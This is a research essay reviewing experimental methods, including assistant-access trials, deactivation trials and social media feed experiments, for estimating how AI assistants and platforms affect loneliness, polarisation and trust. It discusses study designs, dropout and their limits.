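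Fang and colleagues (2025) ran a longer trial, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to use text or voice and to talk about different kinds of subject. The finding that attracted the most attention was that people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and spent less time with others. But participants chose how much to use it, so lonely people may have used it more.

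### Trials of access to an assistant

Most of these trials compare one kind of chatbot with another. A comparison between having an assistant and not having one, with trust among the outcomes, is more important for the aggregate effect. *AI Chatbots as a Source of Political Information* (Eke and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison in Benin, with about 3,000 students recruited at two public universities around the presidential election of April 2026. A third of them receive nothing, a third get free access to a general chatbot through WhatsApp and encouragement to use it, and a third get a fact-checking chatbot as well. The outcomes include political knowledge, voting, trust in institutions and satisfaction with democracy. The trial runs until June 2027, and its registry entry lists no results yet.

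Benin is a good place for such a trial because only 32% of people there have internet access, so fewer members of the control group will already have an assistant. But interference between the groups is likely, because a student without the chatbot may share a room with one who has it and hear about its answers on the candidates.

A still larger trial would give 12,000 people in Latin America different AI tools and news reports and follow their political attitudes for several weeks. Cao (2024) registered it more than two years ago as *Estimating the Political Impacts of Artificial Intelligence*, but in September 2026 the entry still described it as "in development" and contained no results. Another trial, planned around Brazil's October 2026 elections, would have people who distrust the electoral authorities hold short AI-led conversations on WhatsApp. The University of Virginia's *Testing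 Digital Interventions to Strengthen Electoral Trust* (2026) describes the design but reports no findings. This trial would be the most direct test so far of whether such conversations restore trust in an institution, rather than correct a belief about it.

Even with results from all three, a trial of this kind identifies only the effect of a given assistant on the people who use it, over a given period and compared with a given alternative. It doesn't measure the effect of ambient exposure, which both groups share. It also normally misses effects on the people participants live and argue with, because nobody surveys them.

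An early experiment shows that trials can also measure effects on people who don't use the assistant. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, paired people for online conversations about a divisive political issue and gave one member of some pairs an AI assistant that suggested ways to phrase messages. The assisted person's partner reported a better conversation. Both became more willing to let political opponents express and advocate their views, and neither changed their position on the policy. A trial that surveyed only the person with the assistant would have missed the effects on the partner. Still, the method covers only one person beyond the user, in a conversation that the researchers arranged.

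Velez and colleagues gave their control group an ordinary assistant, so their trial measures the added effect of a hidden instruction, not the effect of using an assistant for eight weeks. In countries where assistants are already common, a control group with no assistant would be hard to find among people who want one. Researchers can instead start with people who already use an assistant and ask some of them to stop.

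## Trials that take the service away

In a deactivation experiment, randomly chosen users stop using a service for a time. The method comes from research on social media and suits a service that most people who want it already use. Giving ChatGPT to adults who don't use it would mostly show how it affects reluctant newcomers. Taking it away from daily users can show how it affects them, but only if stopping reverses the effects of using it.

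### How researchers get people to stop

*The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest trials of this kind, one with Facebook users and one with Instagram users. Both took place before the American presidential election of 2020. Academics ran them with Meta, which owns both services. Meta paid for the research, but the academics had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block publication.

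Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users. About 673,000 clicked on the invitation, and 19,857 entered the main analysis, roughly one in 500 of those invited. The analysis included only people who used Facebook for more than 15 minutes a day, because stopping would have little effect on someone who rarely opens it.

Before assigning anyone to a group, the researchers asked people whether they would leave Facebook for one week for $25 and for six weeks for $150. If they had made the offer after assigning people, those who could not do without Facebook would have dropped out of the six-week group only, making the groups less alike. Asking first kept such people out of both groups, so the trial provides no evidence about users who would want more than $25 a week.

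The researchers then randomly assigned 27% of participants to stay off the service for six weeks. The others stayed off for one week and served as the control group. Because everyone was paid to stay off, both groups had similar reasons to remain in the study and similar guesses about what the researchers hoped to find. The comparison covers the five weeks when only the first group was off the service.

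Meta switched off the accounts, though participants could log back in if they gave up their payment. In the six-week group, the share using Facebook on a given day fell from about 90% to between 15% and 20%. The researchers scaled up their results to estimate the effect of stopping completely, much as Velez and colleagues did to estimate the effect of the covert arguments on the people they reached.

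The result also depends on what people do with the freed time. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) analysed phone records from some of the same participants. People who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it but only 9 fewer minutes on apps altogether. People who left Instagram replaced all of that time with other apps. The trials therefore mostly compare Facebook and Instagram with other apps, and provide less evidence about how either compares with time spent with friends. Someone who gives up ChatGPT may likewise turn to a search engine and read its AI summaries.

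Researchers usually survey people again some weeks after the service returns to see whether any effect lasts. They can also check whether people go back to their old habits. After their accounts came back, people in the six-week group spent 23% less time on Facebook than the control group.

### What happened when people left Facebook

In an earlier randomised trial of 2,897 people, researchers paid one group to leave Facebook for the four weeks before the congressional elections of November 2018. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) reports that those who left were happier but knew less about the news. They spent more time offline, both watching television alone and socialising with family and friends. The gap between the parties' supporters on policy issues shrank by 0.10 SD. Affective polarisation fell by 0.06 SD, too little to distinguish from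 chance in a trial of this size.

The 2020 trial confirmed the effects on news knowledge and mood. Knowledge of recent events fell by 0.098 SD among people who left Facebook, and an index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 SD. People who left may also have become slightly better at rejecting false stories (0.042 SD), but this result did not meet the researchers' threshold for significance. Because the two kinds of knowledge moved in opposite directions, an index combining them barely changed.

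The trials differ on polarisation. In 2020, leaving Facebook had no detectable effect on polarisation over issues, and the confidence interval excluded effects larger than 0.04 SD in either direction. Allcott and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because political news from other sources was so plentiful before the presidential election that leaving one platform made little difference, or because the surveys asked about different issues. Affective polarisation fell by 0.031 SD, which was also not statistically significant. It has grown by about 0.021 SD a year in the United States since 1978, so the estimated fall equals about a year and a half of growth. If Facebook contributes to polarisation, the effect is either small or takes longer than five weeks to build up.

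The outcome closest to institutional trust was an index of agreement with six statements, including that elections are free of fraud and that all adult citizens have an equal opportunity to vote. Leaving Facebook did not change it on average, and the interval again excluded effects larger than 0.04 SD. But leaving seems to have made heavier users regard the election as more legitimate. Participants got their accounts back just after election day, so the trial missed the weeks when claims of a stolen election circulated most widely. People who left came to trust political information on Facebook slightly less, but their trust in other news sources did not change.

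The history of these trials is a reason for caution about early results on AI. Seven earlier experiments in which people spent at least a week away from social media found improvements in well-being of 0.02 to 0.47 SD, and the largest came from a trial with 140 people. Their average, weighted by precision, was 0.11 SD, nearly twice the effect in the much larger Facebook trial.

### Two weeks without AI assistants

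Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, applied the method to AI assistants between May and July 2026. They screened 7,900 American ChatGPT users on Prolific and enrolled 625. Participants had to have used ChatGPT for at least a month, use it as their main assistant for at least 15 minutes a day, browse with Chrome, and be willing to give up AI assistants for $40 a week. The researchers randomly assigned 306 participants to abstain for 14 days and 319, the control group, to abstain for one day. A grant from OpenAI helped pay participants, but the company had no role in the design or analysis.

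A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites during each participant's abstention period. It also checked the list of recent conversations in the participant's ChatGPT account, which would reveal messages sent from a phone. The researchers could learn about the use of other assistants on phones only from participants' own reports. Among those who completed the final survey, 81% of the two-week group and 92% of the control group abstained for their whole assigned period.

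Productivity was the most frequent use of AI for 84% of participants, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in the conversations the team collected. The trial therefore tests something quite different from Ibrahim and colleagues' study of sycophancy, in which people discussed personal problems with a chatbot.

The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if abstaining had no effect. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

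| Outcome | Two-week group compared with control | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 SD | 0.03 |
| Frequency of in-person interaction | +0.18 SD | 0.02 |
| Social support | +0.10 SD | 0.02 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 SD | 0.05 (just above the threshold) |
| Daily time spent socialising | +0.13 SD | 0.08 |
| Daily time spent working | −0.05 SD | 0.58 |
| Loneliness two weeks after AI returned | −0.16 SD | 0.02 |

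Abstaining had no significant effect on mood or general well-being. The difference in time spent socialising was not significant on average, but it grew over the two weeks, as did the difference in the daily number of social interactions.

Zhao and colleagues think that assistants displace human company even when people use them for work, because someone who can ask ChatGPT for a recipe or an idea has less reason to ask a relative or a colleague. Participants' accounts only partly support this. When asked how their social interactions had changed, 41.5% of the two-week group described improvements and 42.3% described little or no change. Only 7.7% mentioned turning to people for help or company that they would otherwise have sought from AI. More (18.8%) described seeking company in general, for instance by staying longer in conversations, and 9.2% mentioned more free time or fewer distractions.

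The researchers also found that people who socialised more after one week tended to be less lonely at the end. But they did not randomly assign how much people socialised, and people who feel less lonely may go out more.

### How strong the evidence is

The most obvious weakness is that 14% of the two-week group and 26% of the control group did not complete the final survey. In the 2020 Facebook trial, the figures were 9% and 11%. If some control participants became busy with friends and stopped answering surveys, while equally busy people in the two-week group kept going with $80 at stake, the remaining control participants would be lonelier on average than the full control group. Abstaining would then appear to reduce loneliness even if it had no effect.

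The gap in completion is 11.7 percentage points, so roughly 14% (11.7 / 85.9) of the control participants who would have finished if assigned to the two-week group are missing. To produce the whole effect of 0.10 SD, the missing participants would need to have ended up about 0.7 SD (0.10 / 0.14) less lonely than the remaining control participants, which is hard to believe over two weeks. But the reported p-value implies a 95% interval from about −0.19 to −0.01 SD, so a difference of only 0.1 SD between the missing and remaining participants would be enough to make the interval include zero. Zhao and colleagues obtained similar estimates after reweighting the data to account for dropout, but reweighting can correct only for characteristics that the surveys recorded.

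The social outcomes were all self-reported, and participants knew how long they had abstained. Some may have expected to feel better without AI, or may have made an effort to see people because the study had drawn their attention to their social lives. Self-reports have been misleading before. In the 2018 Facebook trial, they suggested a larger shift to offline activities than the phone records did in 2020.

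The follow-up survey gives another reason to doubt the reported improvements in participants' social lives. Two weeks after they could use AI again, the two-week group reported spending 0.43 SD less time on it than the control group. Yet the groups' use did not differ significantly in the ChatGPT records that 326 participants agreed to share. The records cover one assistant and only some of the participants, so both results could be right. But if people exaggerated how much they had cut back, they may have exaggerated the social improvements too.

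It is also puzzling that the effect on loneliness persisted. If AI replaces time with other people, the difference should shrink once people have AI again, but the estimate grew from 0.10 to 0.16 SD. Participants may have formed habits that lasted, such as eating lunch with colleagues. The result could also be due to chance, since only 442 people answered the follow-up.

The study was designed to detect effects of at least 0.3 SD, three times the effect it found on loneliness. Surveying the same people repeatedly made the estimate more precise than a single comparison, which helps explain how a smaller effect reached significance. Still, in a study too small to detect a modest effect reliably, such an effect usually reaches significance only when chance exaggerates it. The true effect on loneliness may therefore be smaller than 0.10 SD, as the effect of social media on well-being turned out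 to be. The lack of a significant effect on mood is equally inconclusive, because a trial of this size would probably miss an improvement as small as the 0.060 SD that the Facebook trial found.

Finally, all participants had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week. People who already worried about relying on it too much may have welcomed a reason to stop. People who need an assistant to do their jobs would probably have refused, so the result may not apply to those who depend on assistants most.

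Despite these weaknesses, the trial is the most direct evidence so far that practical use of assistants may reduce contact between people, though the size of the reduction is uncertain.

### What it would take to measure trust

Zhao and colleagues did not list social or institutional trust among their outcomes, and neither can be inferred from loneliness. A person who spends two weeks asking a relative for recipes may feel less lonely without changing their opinion of strangers or courts. Trust questions would add only a few minutes to the survey, but interpreting the answers would require changes to the design.

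The questions should mention strangers, because people who see more of their friends during the trial may otherwise think of those friends when they answer. Researchers should ask the questions before and after the abstention, and put them ahead of any questions about AI, since Collins and Jones found that merely mentioning AI lowered trust in the police.

The trial would also have to be larger. The interval for loneliness extends about 0.09 SD on either side of the estimate. Narrowing that to 0.04 SD, the precision the Facebook trial reached for election legitimacy, would take about five times as many people, or 3,000, if trust were measured as precisely as loneliness. At Zhao and colleagues' rates, payments to participants would come to roughly $200,000, which is affordable for a developer or a government but a lot for a university department.

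Recruitment would be harder to fix. People who distrust institutions are probably less willing to let a university's software inspect their ChatGPT accounts, so a trial measuring trust could end up with few distrustful participants. A developer could deactivate accounts itself, as Meta did, but some people distrust developers too.

Two weeks may also be too short for trust to change. Loneliness can change after a few good conversations, but trust in most people or in the courts rests on years of experience. A trial that found no change in trust after two weeks would show that assistants have no quick, reversible effect on it, but they could still have a slow one.

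### One person without AI in a society that uses it

During the trial, colleagues of people in the two-week group could still draft emails with assistants, and a participant's friend might have checked with ChatGPT before giving advice. The control group had the same ambient exposure, so this trial, like those that assign people to use an assistant, does not measure the effects of that exposure.

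One person giving up a service can also have different effects from everyone giving it up. Suppose a participant without AI asks her neighbour about a tax form. The neighbour still has ChatGPT, so he has no reason to ask her anything in return. If neither had an assistant, they might ask each other for help, and the trial would understate how much contact assistants displace. The trial could instead overstate it if the neighbour has time to help only because his assistant saves him an hour a day.

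An experiment on social media shows how much the value of leaving a service can depend on whether others leave too. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, used real payments to find out how more than 1,000 American college students valued TikTok and Instagram. To leave TikTok for four weeks while everyone else stayed, users wanted $59 on average. But they would have paid $28 on average for all participating students at their university, including themselves, to leave. For Instagram, users wanted $47 to leave alone and would have paid $10 for everyone to leave. Many said they stayed on the platforms for fear of missing out. A trial that removed one student at a time would have measured a loss, even though most TikTok users thought they would gain if everyone left.

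These amounts measure what students wanted, not how much they trusted each other, and the study did not include AI assistants. It did include navigation apps, which students still valued when asked to imagine everyone giving them up. Assistants may be more like navigation apps than TikTok, since a person can use one alone. But a student who writes essays unaided while the rest of the class uses ChatGPT may feel at a disadvantage that would disappear if nobody used it.

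### Giving up an assistant is not the same as never having had one

People who give up an assistant do not go back to how they were before they had it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu, Christian and colleagues report randomised trials in which 1,222 people worked on mathematics and reading tasks. AI assistance improved performance at first. Once the researchers took it away, those who had relied on it persisted less and did worse.

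This makes Zhao and colleagues' result harder to interpret. Some participants may have asked other people for help because using an assistant had made them less able or willing to solve problems alone. They might have managed without help if they had never used one. The extra contact during the two weeks would then exceed the contact that AI had displaced.

The trial could also understate what adoption had done. Someone who has used ChatGPT for three years may have lost touch with the colleague they used to consult, and two weeks is not long enough to restore that relationship. Zhao and colleagues found that loneliness fell more among people who had had their accounts longer, but did not fall more among those who spent more time on AI each day. Long-standing users might have lost more company to AI or become more dependent on it, and they also differ from newer users in other ways.

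Researchers can learn more from these trials by observing the return of the service as closely as its removal. The University of Calgary's *How AI Chatbots Affect Cognition, Behavior, and Physiology across Access/Abstinence Phases* describes a study in which participants use AI normally, then have a block they can bypass, then a full block, and then return to normal use. They answer questions three times a day. If the effects of removal disappear when AI returns, they probably depend on whether people are currently using it. If they persist, they may come from new habits or from the experience of abstaining. The study concerns thinking, productivity and stress, but the same sequence would work for trust.

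Deactivation trials are also of limited use for improving an assistant. They remove the flattery, the search results and the help with spreadsheets all at once, so researchers cannot tell which of these affects people's social lives. To find out, researchers have to leave the service running and change one feature at a time, as other teams in the 2020 election project did with Facebook and Instagram feeds.

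## What experiments on social media feeds teach

Researchers can also leave people on a service and change what it shows them. Facebook, Instagram and X use ranking algorithms to choose and order the posts in a user's feed, largely by predicting what that user will click on, like or share. In a feed experiment, randomly chosen users get a different ranking for some weeks or months, and researchers compare their attitudes with those of users whose feeds stayed the same. Everyone keeps the service, so the comparison isolates the effect of the ranking. These experiments are closer to the decisions that AI developers face, since developers are far more likely to change how an assistant answers than to withdraw it.

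### The 2020 trials on Facebook and Instagram

The best-known feed experiments come from the same 2020 election project as the deactivation trials. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) ran two of them. One replaced Meta's ranking on Facebook and Instagram with reverse chronological order. The other removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested the popular echo chamber theory that people become more hostile to the other side because they hear mostly from their own. The trial had 23,377 participants and ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. For the treated half, Facebook lowered the ranking of every post from friends, pages and groups that appeared to share the user's political leaning, whether or not the post was about politics.

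| Share of posts seen | Control group | Treated group |
|---|---|---|
| From like-minded sources | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| From sources on the other side | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| From sources that lean neither way | 25.6% | 35.9% |
| Classed as uncivil | 3.15% | 2.81% |
| From accounts that repeatedly posted misinformation | 0.76% | 0.55% |

The average treated user saw 92 like-minded posts a day, compared with 143 in the control group. The team surveyed users between six and thirteen weeks after the trial began and found little effect on eight attitudes, including affective polarisation, belief in false claims and views of the electoral system. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero, and Nyhan and colleagues say they can rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more on any of them.

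The trials by Guess and colleagues found effects on affective polarisation of less than 0.03 SD, too small to distinguish from zero. Removing reshares, however, lowered people's knowledge of the news by about 0.07 SD.

Nyhan and colleagues offer several explanations. Political posts made up only about 7% of what a typical user saw, and Facebook is one source of information among many. Opinions may be especially hard to shift during a bitter presidential campaign. For ethical reasons, the team only reduced like-minded content, and increasing such content might raise polarisation even if reducing it does not lower it.

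### The dispute over the null results

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said the studies added to evidence that social media does little to cause harmful polarisation. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre NZ, which collects scientists' comments for journalists, objected that the researchers had claimed only that changing the algorithm for a few months is unlikely to change political attitudes.

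A year later, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that the control group had used an altered version of Facebook. Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes, many of them meant to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud, which Guess and colleagues had not reported. Using separate Facebook data, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% after election day.

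Guess and colleagues found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, which made Meta's algorithm look like it protected users from misinformation. By a rough calculation, the emergency changes could account for about half of that difference. For every 100 units of untrustworthy content in the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed contained about 59. If the emergency changes cut that content by 24%, the algorithmic feed would have contained about 78 units without them (59 / 0.76), or 22% less than the chronological feed.

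This calculation assumes that the emergency changes did not affect the chronological feed, and that the two teams' measures are comparable. Guess and colleagues counted posts from accounts with repeated misinformation reports, while Bagchi and colleagues counted links to outlets rated poorly for accuracy. The changes came almost halfway through the trial, so the real correction is probably smaller.

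Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. That fairly addresses the general point, but readers could not have learned from it that the system changed during the study. According to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, the editors of *Science* published an editorial because they thought the original conclusions needed a more prominent caveat.

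Bagchi and colleagues measured exposure, though, and did not show that the effect on attitudes would have been different. A chronological feed may have calmed people relative to the ordinary algorithm, and the emergency changes may have hidden this by calming the control group too, but nobody can test that now.

A more basic objection concerns time. Suppose, purely for illustration, that like-minded content on Facebook caused half of the yearly growth in American affective polarisation, or about 0.01 SD a year. The trial removed a third of that content, and the surveys came after roughly two months on average. If the effect builds up in proportion to time and exposure, the trial should have found

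0.01 × (2 / 12) × (1 / 3) ≈ 0.0006 SD.

The smallest effect on affective polarisation that Nyhan and colleagues expected to detect was 0.019 SD, more than thirty times as large. Facebook could therefore have been a major cause of polarisation without the trial detecting it. Nyhan and colleagues accept that their design cannot capture effects that accumulate over years, although they found no sign that the result varied with how long people had been on Facebook.

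The trials also changed the feeds of only a tiny fraction of Facebook's 231 million monthly users in the United States. Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, note that an algorithm can shape attitudes indirectly by changing what people choose to post. A politician who learns that insults spread well will write more of them, and both groups in a trial will see them. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that randomised trials are well suited to studying individual outcomes but poorly suited to society-wide ones such as polarisation.

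None of this shows that social media did polarise America. Polarisation there was rising decades before Facebook existed, and over the same years it fell in some other countries where people also use social media. These trends are better reasons than the null results to doubt that Facebook was the main cause.

### Changing feeds without the company's help

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues found a way to run feed experiments without a platform's permission (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, 2024; final version in *Science*, 2025). Participants installed a browser extension that sent their feed to the researchers' server whenever they opened X. The server reordered the posts and returned them within about three seconds. A language model scored each political post for eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic content, such as dislike of the other party, support for political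 violence and distrust of other people. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it showed at least four of the eight.

The study took place in the summer of 2024, with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans. After three days with an unchanged feed, the extension pushed hostile posts far down some participants' feeds for a week. At the end, they rated the other party 2.11 degrees warmer on the feeling thermometer than a control group did (95% interval 0.15 to 4.06). In a parallel trial, the extension added hostile posts, and participants became 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Most people said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

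The results may differ from those of the Facebook trials because the researchers changed different things. Nyhan and colleagues cut posts by source, which barely affected how much incivility people saw. Piccardi and colleagues cut exposure to hostile posts by 91%, in feeds where about a tenth of the content had been hostile. They also excluded people whose feeds contained hardly any politics. A narrow change to the right content, among people who see a lot of it, can apparently do more than a broad change. But the intervals are wide, the final survey came a day after the trial ended, and effects from trials of this size often shrink in larger ones.

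Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) later ran a larger experiment, reported in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They used a similar extension to change people's Facebook, X and Reddit feeds at once, for up to six months around the 2024 presidential election. They assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives. One alternative ranked compassionate and reasoned posts higher and toxic ones lower, and another added news from 95 credible outlets of varied politics.

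Across the five alternatives together, an index of affective polarisation fell by 0.027 SD, and the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other shrank by about 1.5 degrees. The two alternatives just described had the largest effects, at 0.042 and 0.044 SD. People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (0.038 SD), and their knowledge of the news did not improve, even in the group that saw more news.

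This trial also measured social trust, which rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. If answers had an SD of 25 points, that would be about 0.07 SD. This is one of the few experimental results on how a change to an information service affects trust in other people. But Stray and colleagues had registered trust as a secondary outcome, and when a study tests many outcomes, some will reach significance by chance. Only 3,739 of the 16,823 people who completed the first survey also completed the last. Dropout was similar in every group, so it probably did not create the effect, but the people who stayed may not be typical.

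The extension worked only in desktop browsers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones. Stray and colleagues expect the effect would be larger if a platform changed everyone's feed, partly because writers would adapt to the new ranking. That is plausible, but their trial could not test it.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X users could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, which made another kind of trial possible. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 American users to stay on a randomly assigned setting for about seven weeks that summer. Some had to switch the algorithm on, some had to switch it off, and the rest kept the setting they already had.

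Switching the algorithmic feed on moved users' opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 SD. For example, they gave higher priority to immigration and crime and viewed Ukraine's president less favourably. Switching it off had no detectable effect (0.017 SD), although that comparison included more than three times as many people. Neither switch changed affective polarisation.

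The accounts that people followed may explain this result. The algorithm showed users posts from conservative activists, and some users began to follow these activists. People who switched the algorithm off kept following the accounts it had led them to, so much of what had influenced them stayed in their feeds. Users who had chosen the chronological feed before the study may also differ from those who had kept the default, in ways the researchers could not measure.

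If this explanation is right, the 2020 trials tested removing Meta's algorithm when they needed to test introducing it. People had already used the algorithm for years, so replacing it for three months might not change their attitudes even if it had changed them earlier. Trials that take away an AI assistant have the same weakness.

A fourth trial suggests how a feed might affect trust without changing anybody's politics. *Detox for Social Media*, from the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research, describes how Brady and colleagues built three feeds for Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders write ranking algorithms. They assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to the feeds for two months around the 2024 election. One feed, like those of the large platforms, favoured posts likely to attract engagement. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* reports that people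 with this feed overestimated how much partisans dislike each other. Someone who wrongly thinks the public is full of hatred has a reason to trust strangers less, but this finding does not show that the feed reduced trust.

The newer trials provide good evidence that feeds can affect political attitudes. But the effects they found on feelings towards the other party are small, and depend on which content changes and on whether researchers add an influence or remove one.

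### Who controlled the research

Meta paid for the 2020 project but had no veto over its results. Some of the researchers worked for Meta, but the lead academics took no money from it and registered their plans before seeing any data. The project also appointed an outsider, Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, to observe the work as it happened. Reason's *Our News Feeds, Ourselves* (2023) quotes his description of the research as "independent," "rigorous," and "ethical."

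In *Independence by Permission* (2023), Wagner argued that the findings were trustworthy but that the project should not be a model for future collaborations. According to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, Meta was closely involved in shaping the questions, methods and workflow. The outside academics could not inspect the raw data. They could decide how to analyse the variables they had, but a company controls which variables exist and what its engineers tell researchers.

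The definitions partly depended on Meta too. Facebook's own software classified people as liberal or conservative, and its records determined which accounts counted as repeat spreaders of misinformation. *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), a University of Technology Sydney critique of a later study, argues that such records miss most misleading material. It cites an estimate that unflagged misleading posts about COVID vaccines had 46 times the total impact of those that fact-checkers flagged.

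González-Bailón and Lazer, who were members of the project, defend it in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work* (2025). They reject the charge that they let an industry partner control the coding of variables, but agree that companies have too much power over access to data. The emergency changes are the more serious problem, because even an honest analysis could not have corrected for something the published study did not report. Bagchi and colleagues observe that although scientists register their plans in advance, platforms do not register changes to their algorithms. A company that knew it was being studied could even improve its algorithm just for the study.

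Independent trials avoid some of these problems but have others. Gauthier and colleagues had to rely mostly on participants' word that they had kept to their assigned setting, and had too few people to compare subgroups reliably. They also could not know whether X changed its algorithm during the study. A browser extension lets researchers control the ranking, but only on a computer and only for people willing to install it.

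### A holdout for AI assistants

The equivalent for an assistant is a holdout, a randomly chosen set of users who do not receive a change that everyone else gets. A developer could keep some consenting users on an older model for six months while the rest move to the new one. Or it could keep the model the same and give some users a setting that makes the assistant less agreeable. Before the assignment, and again after three and six months, both groups would answer questions about their trust in strangers, in people they know and in institutions.

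Comparing users of an older model with users of its successor can show that an update affected trust, but not why, because the models differ in knowledge, speed and tone. A holdout over GPT-4o's first year would have measured the combined effect of five major updates. Changing only the model's agreeableness can show whether that trait itself affects trust, provided that every other update reaches both groups at the same time. The developer would need to keep a dated public record of those updates to avoid repeating the trouble over Facebook's emergency changes.

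Participants should not know which version they have and should be free to leave. It would also be sensible to adopt Nyhan and colleagues' rule of ending the intervention early if it affects people's welfare much more than expected. Gauthier and colleagues' result suggests including new users and assigning them a setting at random when they open their accounts. A trial limited to people who have used a flattering assistant for two years could miss effects that have already happened.

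Three features of assistants make such a trial harder than a feed experiment.

**Conversations are free-form.** Gauthier and colleagues' extension could record the first 100 posts a participant would see under either setting, so they knew exactly how the feeds differed. A researcher can send a user's first message to two versions of an assistant, but the second message depends on the first answer, so the conversations diverge. Many users will also never encounter the difference, because a less agreeable assistant corrects a spreadsheet formula in much the same way as a flattering one. If the setting changed trust by 0.1 SD among the fifth of users who discuss personal matters (both figures are invented) and had no effect on the others, the average effect would be only 0.02 SD. Piccardi and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by recruiting people whose feeds already contained politics.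 A developer could likewise recruit people who had often asked for personal advice, as long as it selected them before assigning the setting.

An assistant's memory can carry the effects of one setting into the next. Suppose a woman complained about her sister in January and the assistant stored a note that the sister is manipulative. If she moves to the less agreeable setting in March, that note may still affect its advice, much as the accounts people had followed on X stayed in their feeds. Researchers could clear the assistant's memory for both groups at the start, but then nobody in the trial would have the assistant they were used to. New accounts avoid the problem. Older and newer models may also handle memory differently, which would add another difference between the groups.

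**Users can go elsewhere.** Someone who leaves Facebook loses their friends' posts, but someone who dislikes ChatGPT's tone can ask Gemini the same question. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, just over half of participants preferred the sycophantic version when they could choose. If people assigned a less sycophantic assistant switch to a rival that flatters them, both groups end up with flattery and the measured effect shrinks. As in any randomised trial, researchers have to survey everyone they assigned, including those who have stopped using the product. They should also ask which other assistants people use.

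A browser extension might change the products of competing developers, which no single developer can do. Stray and colleagues used one to alter three social networks at once, and a similar extension could add the same hidden instruction, such as a request for candour, to the messages participants send to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Participants who switched between those products would still receive much the same treatment. The extension would not work in the phone apps, and it could not keep a model running after its developer retired it.

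## Natural experiments: launches, bans, outages and updates

The trials in earlier sections relied on volunteers, and few lasted more than a few months. A natural experiment is an event outside the researcher's control, such as a ban or a staggered launch, that changes some people's exposure to AI assistants but not that of comparable others. It can affect a whole town for years, so it can reveal slow effects that a trial would miss. But nobody assigns the exposure at random, so researchers have to argue that the groups they compare would have followed the same trend without the event.

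### Subtracting one change from another

The usual method is difference-in-differences. It takes the change in the exposed group and subtracts the change in a comparison group over the same period:

effect = (exposed after − exposed before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

Suppose, with invented figures, that an assistant becomes available in one region but not in the region next door. The share of people who trust strangers falls from 40% to 37% in the first region and from 46% to 45% in the second. The estimated effect is (37 − 40) − (45 − 46) = −2 percentage points. The subtraction removes the lasting gap between the regions and whatever lowered trust by a point in both.

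This works only if trust in the first region would also have fallen by one point without the assistant. Researchers call this the parallel-trends assumption, and nobody can check it directly, because it concerns something that didn't happen. If factories were closing in the first region and trust there would have fallen by two points anyway, the assistant's true effect is −1. The formula gives the true effect plus any difference between the trends the two groups would have had without the event.

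Researchers can run a placebo test by applying the formula to an earlier date, as if the event had happened then. The result should be close to zero. If it isn't, the groups were already drifting apart. A result near zero makes the assumption more believable, but two groups that moved together for years can still diverge for an unrelated reason in the month of the event.

### Television, cable news, Facebook and mobile internet

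The closest precedent for research on trust comes from Indonesia. In *Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?*, Olken (2009) compared more than 600 villages in East and Central Java, where mountains block the signal from some transmitters but not others. People in villages with better reception spent more time on television and radio, took part in fewer social activities and reported less trust. Each additional television channel was associated with about 7% fewer social groups in a village and about 11% fewer group meetings attended by the average adult. But better reception had no visible effect on discussion at official village meetings or on corruption in a road project, so village government seems to have been largely unaffected.

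Olken mainly compares villages with each other rather than comparing how they changed over time. This requires a stronger assumption than parallel trends, namely that villages behind a mountain would have been as trusting as the others if they had had the same reception. Olken adjusted for things like elevation, but villages with poor reception may also be harder for visitors to reach, which could itself affect trust.

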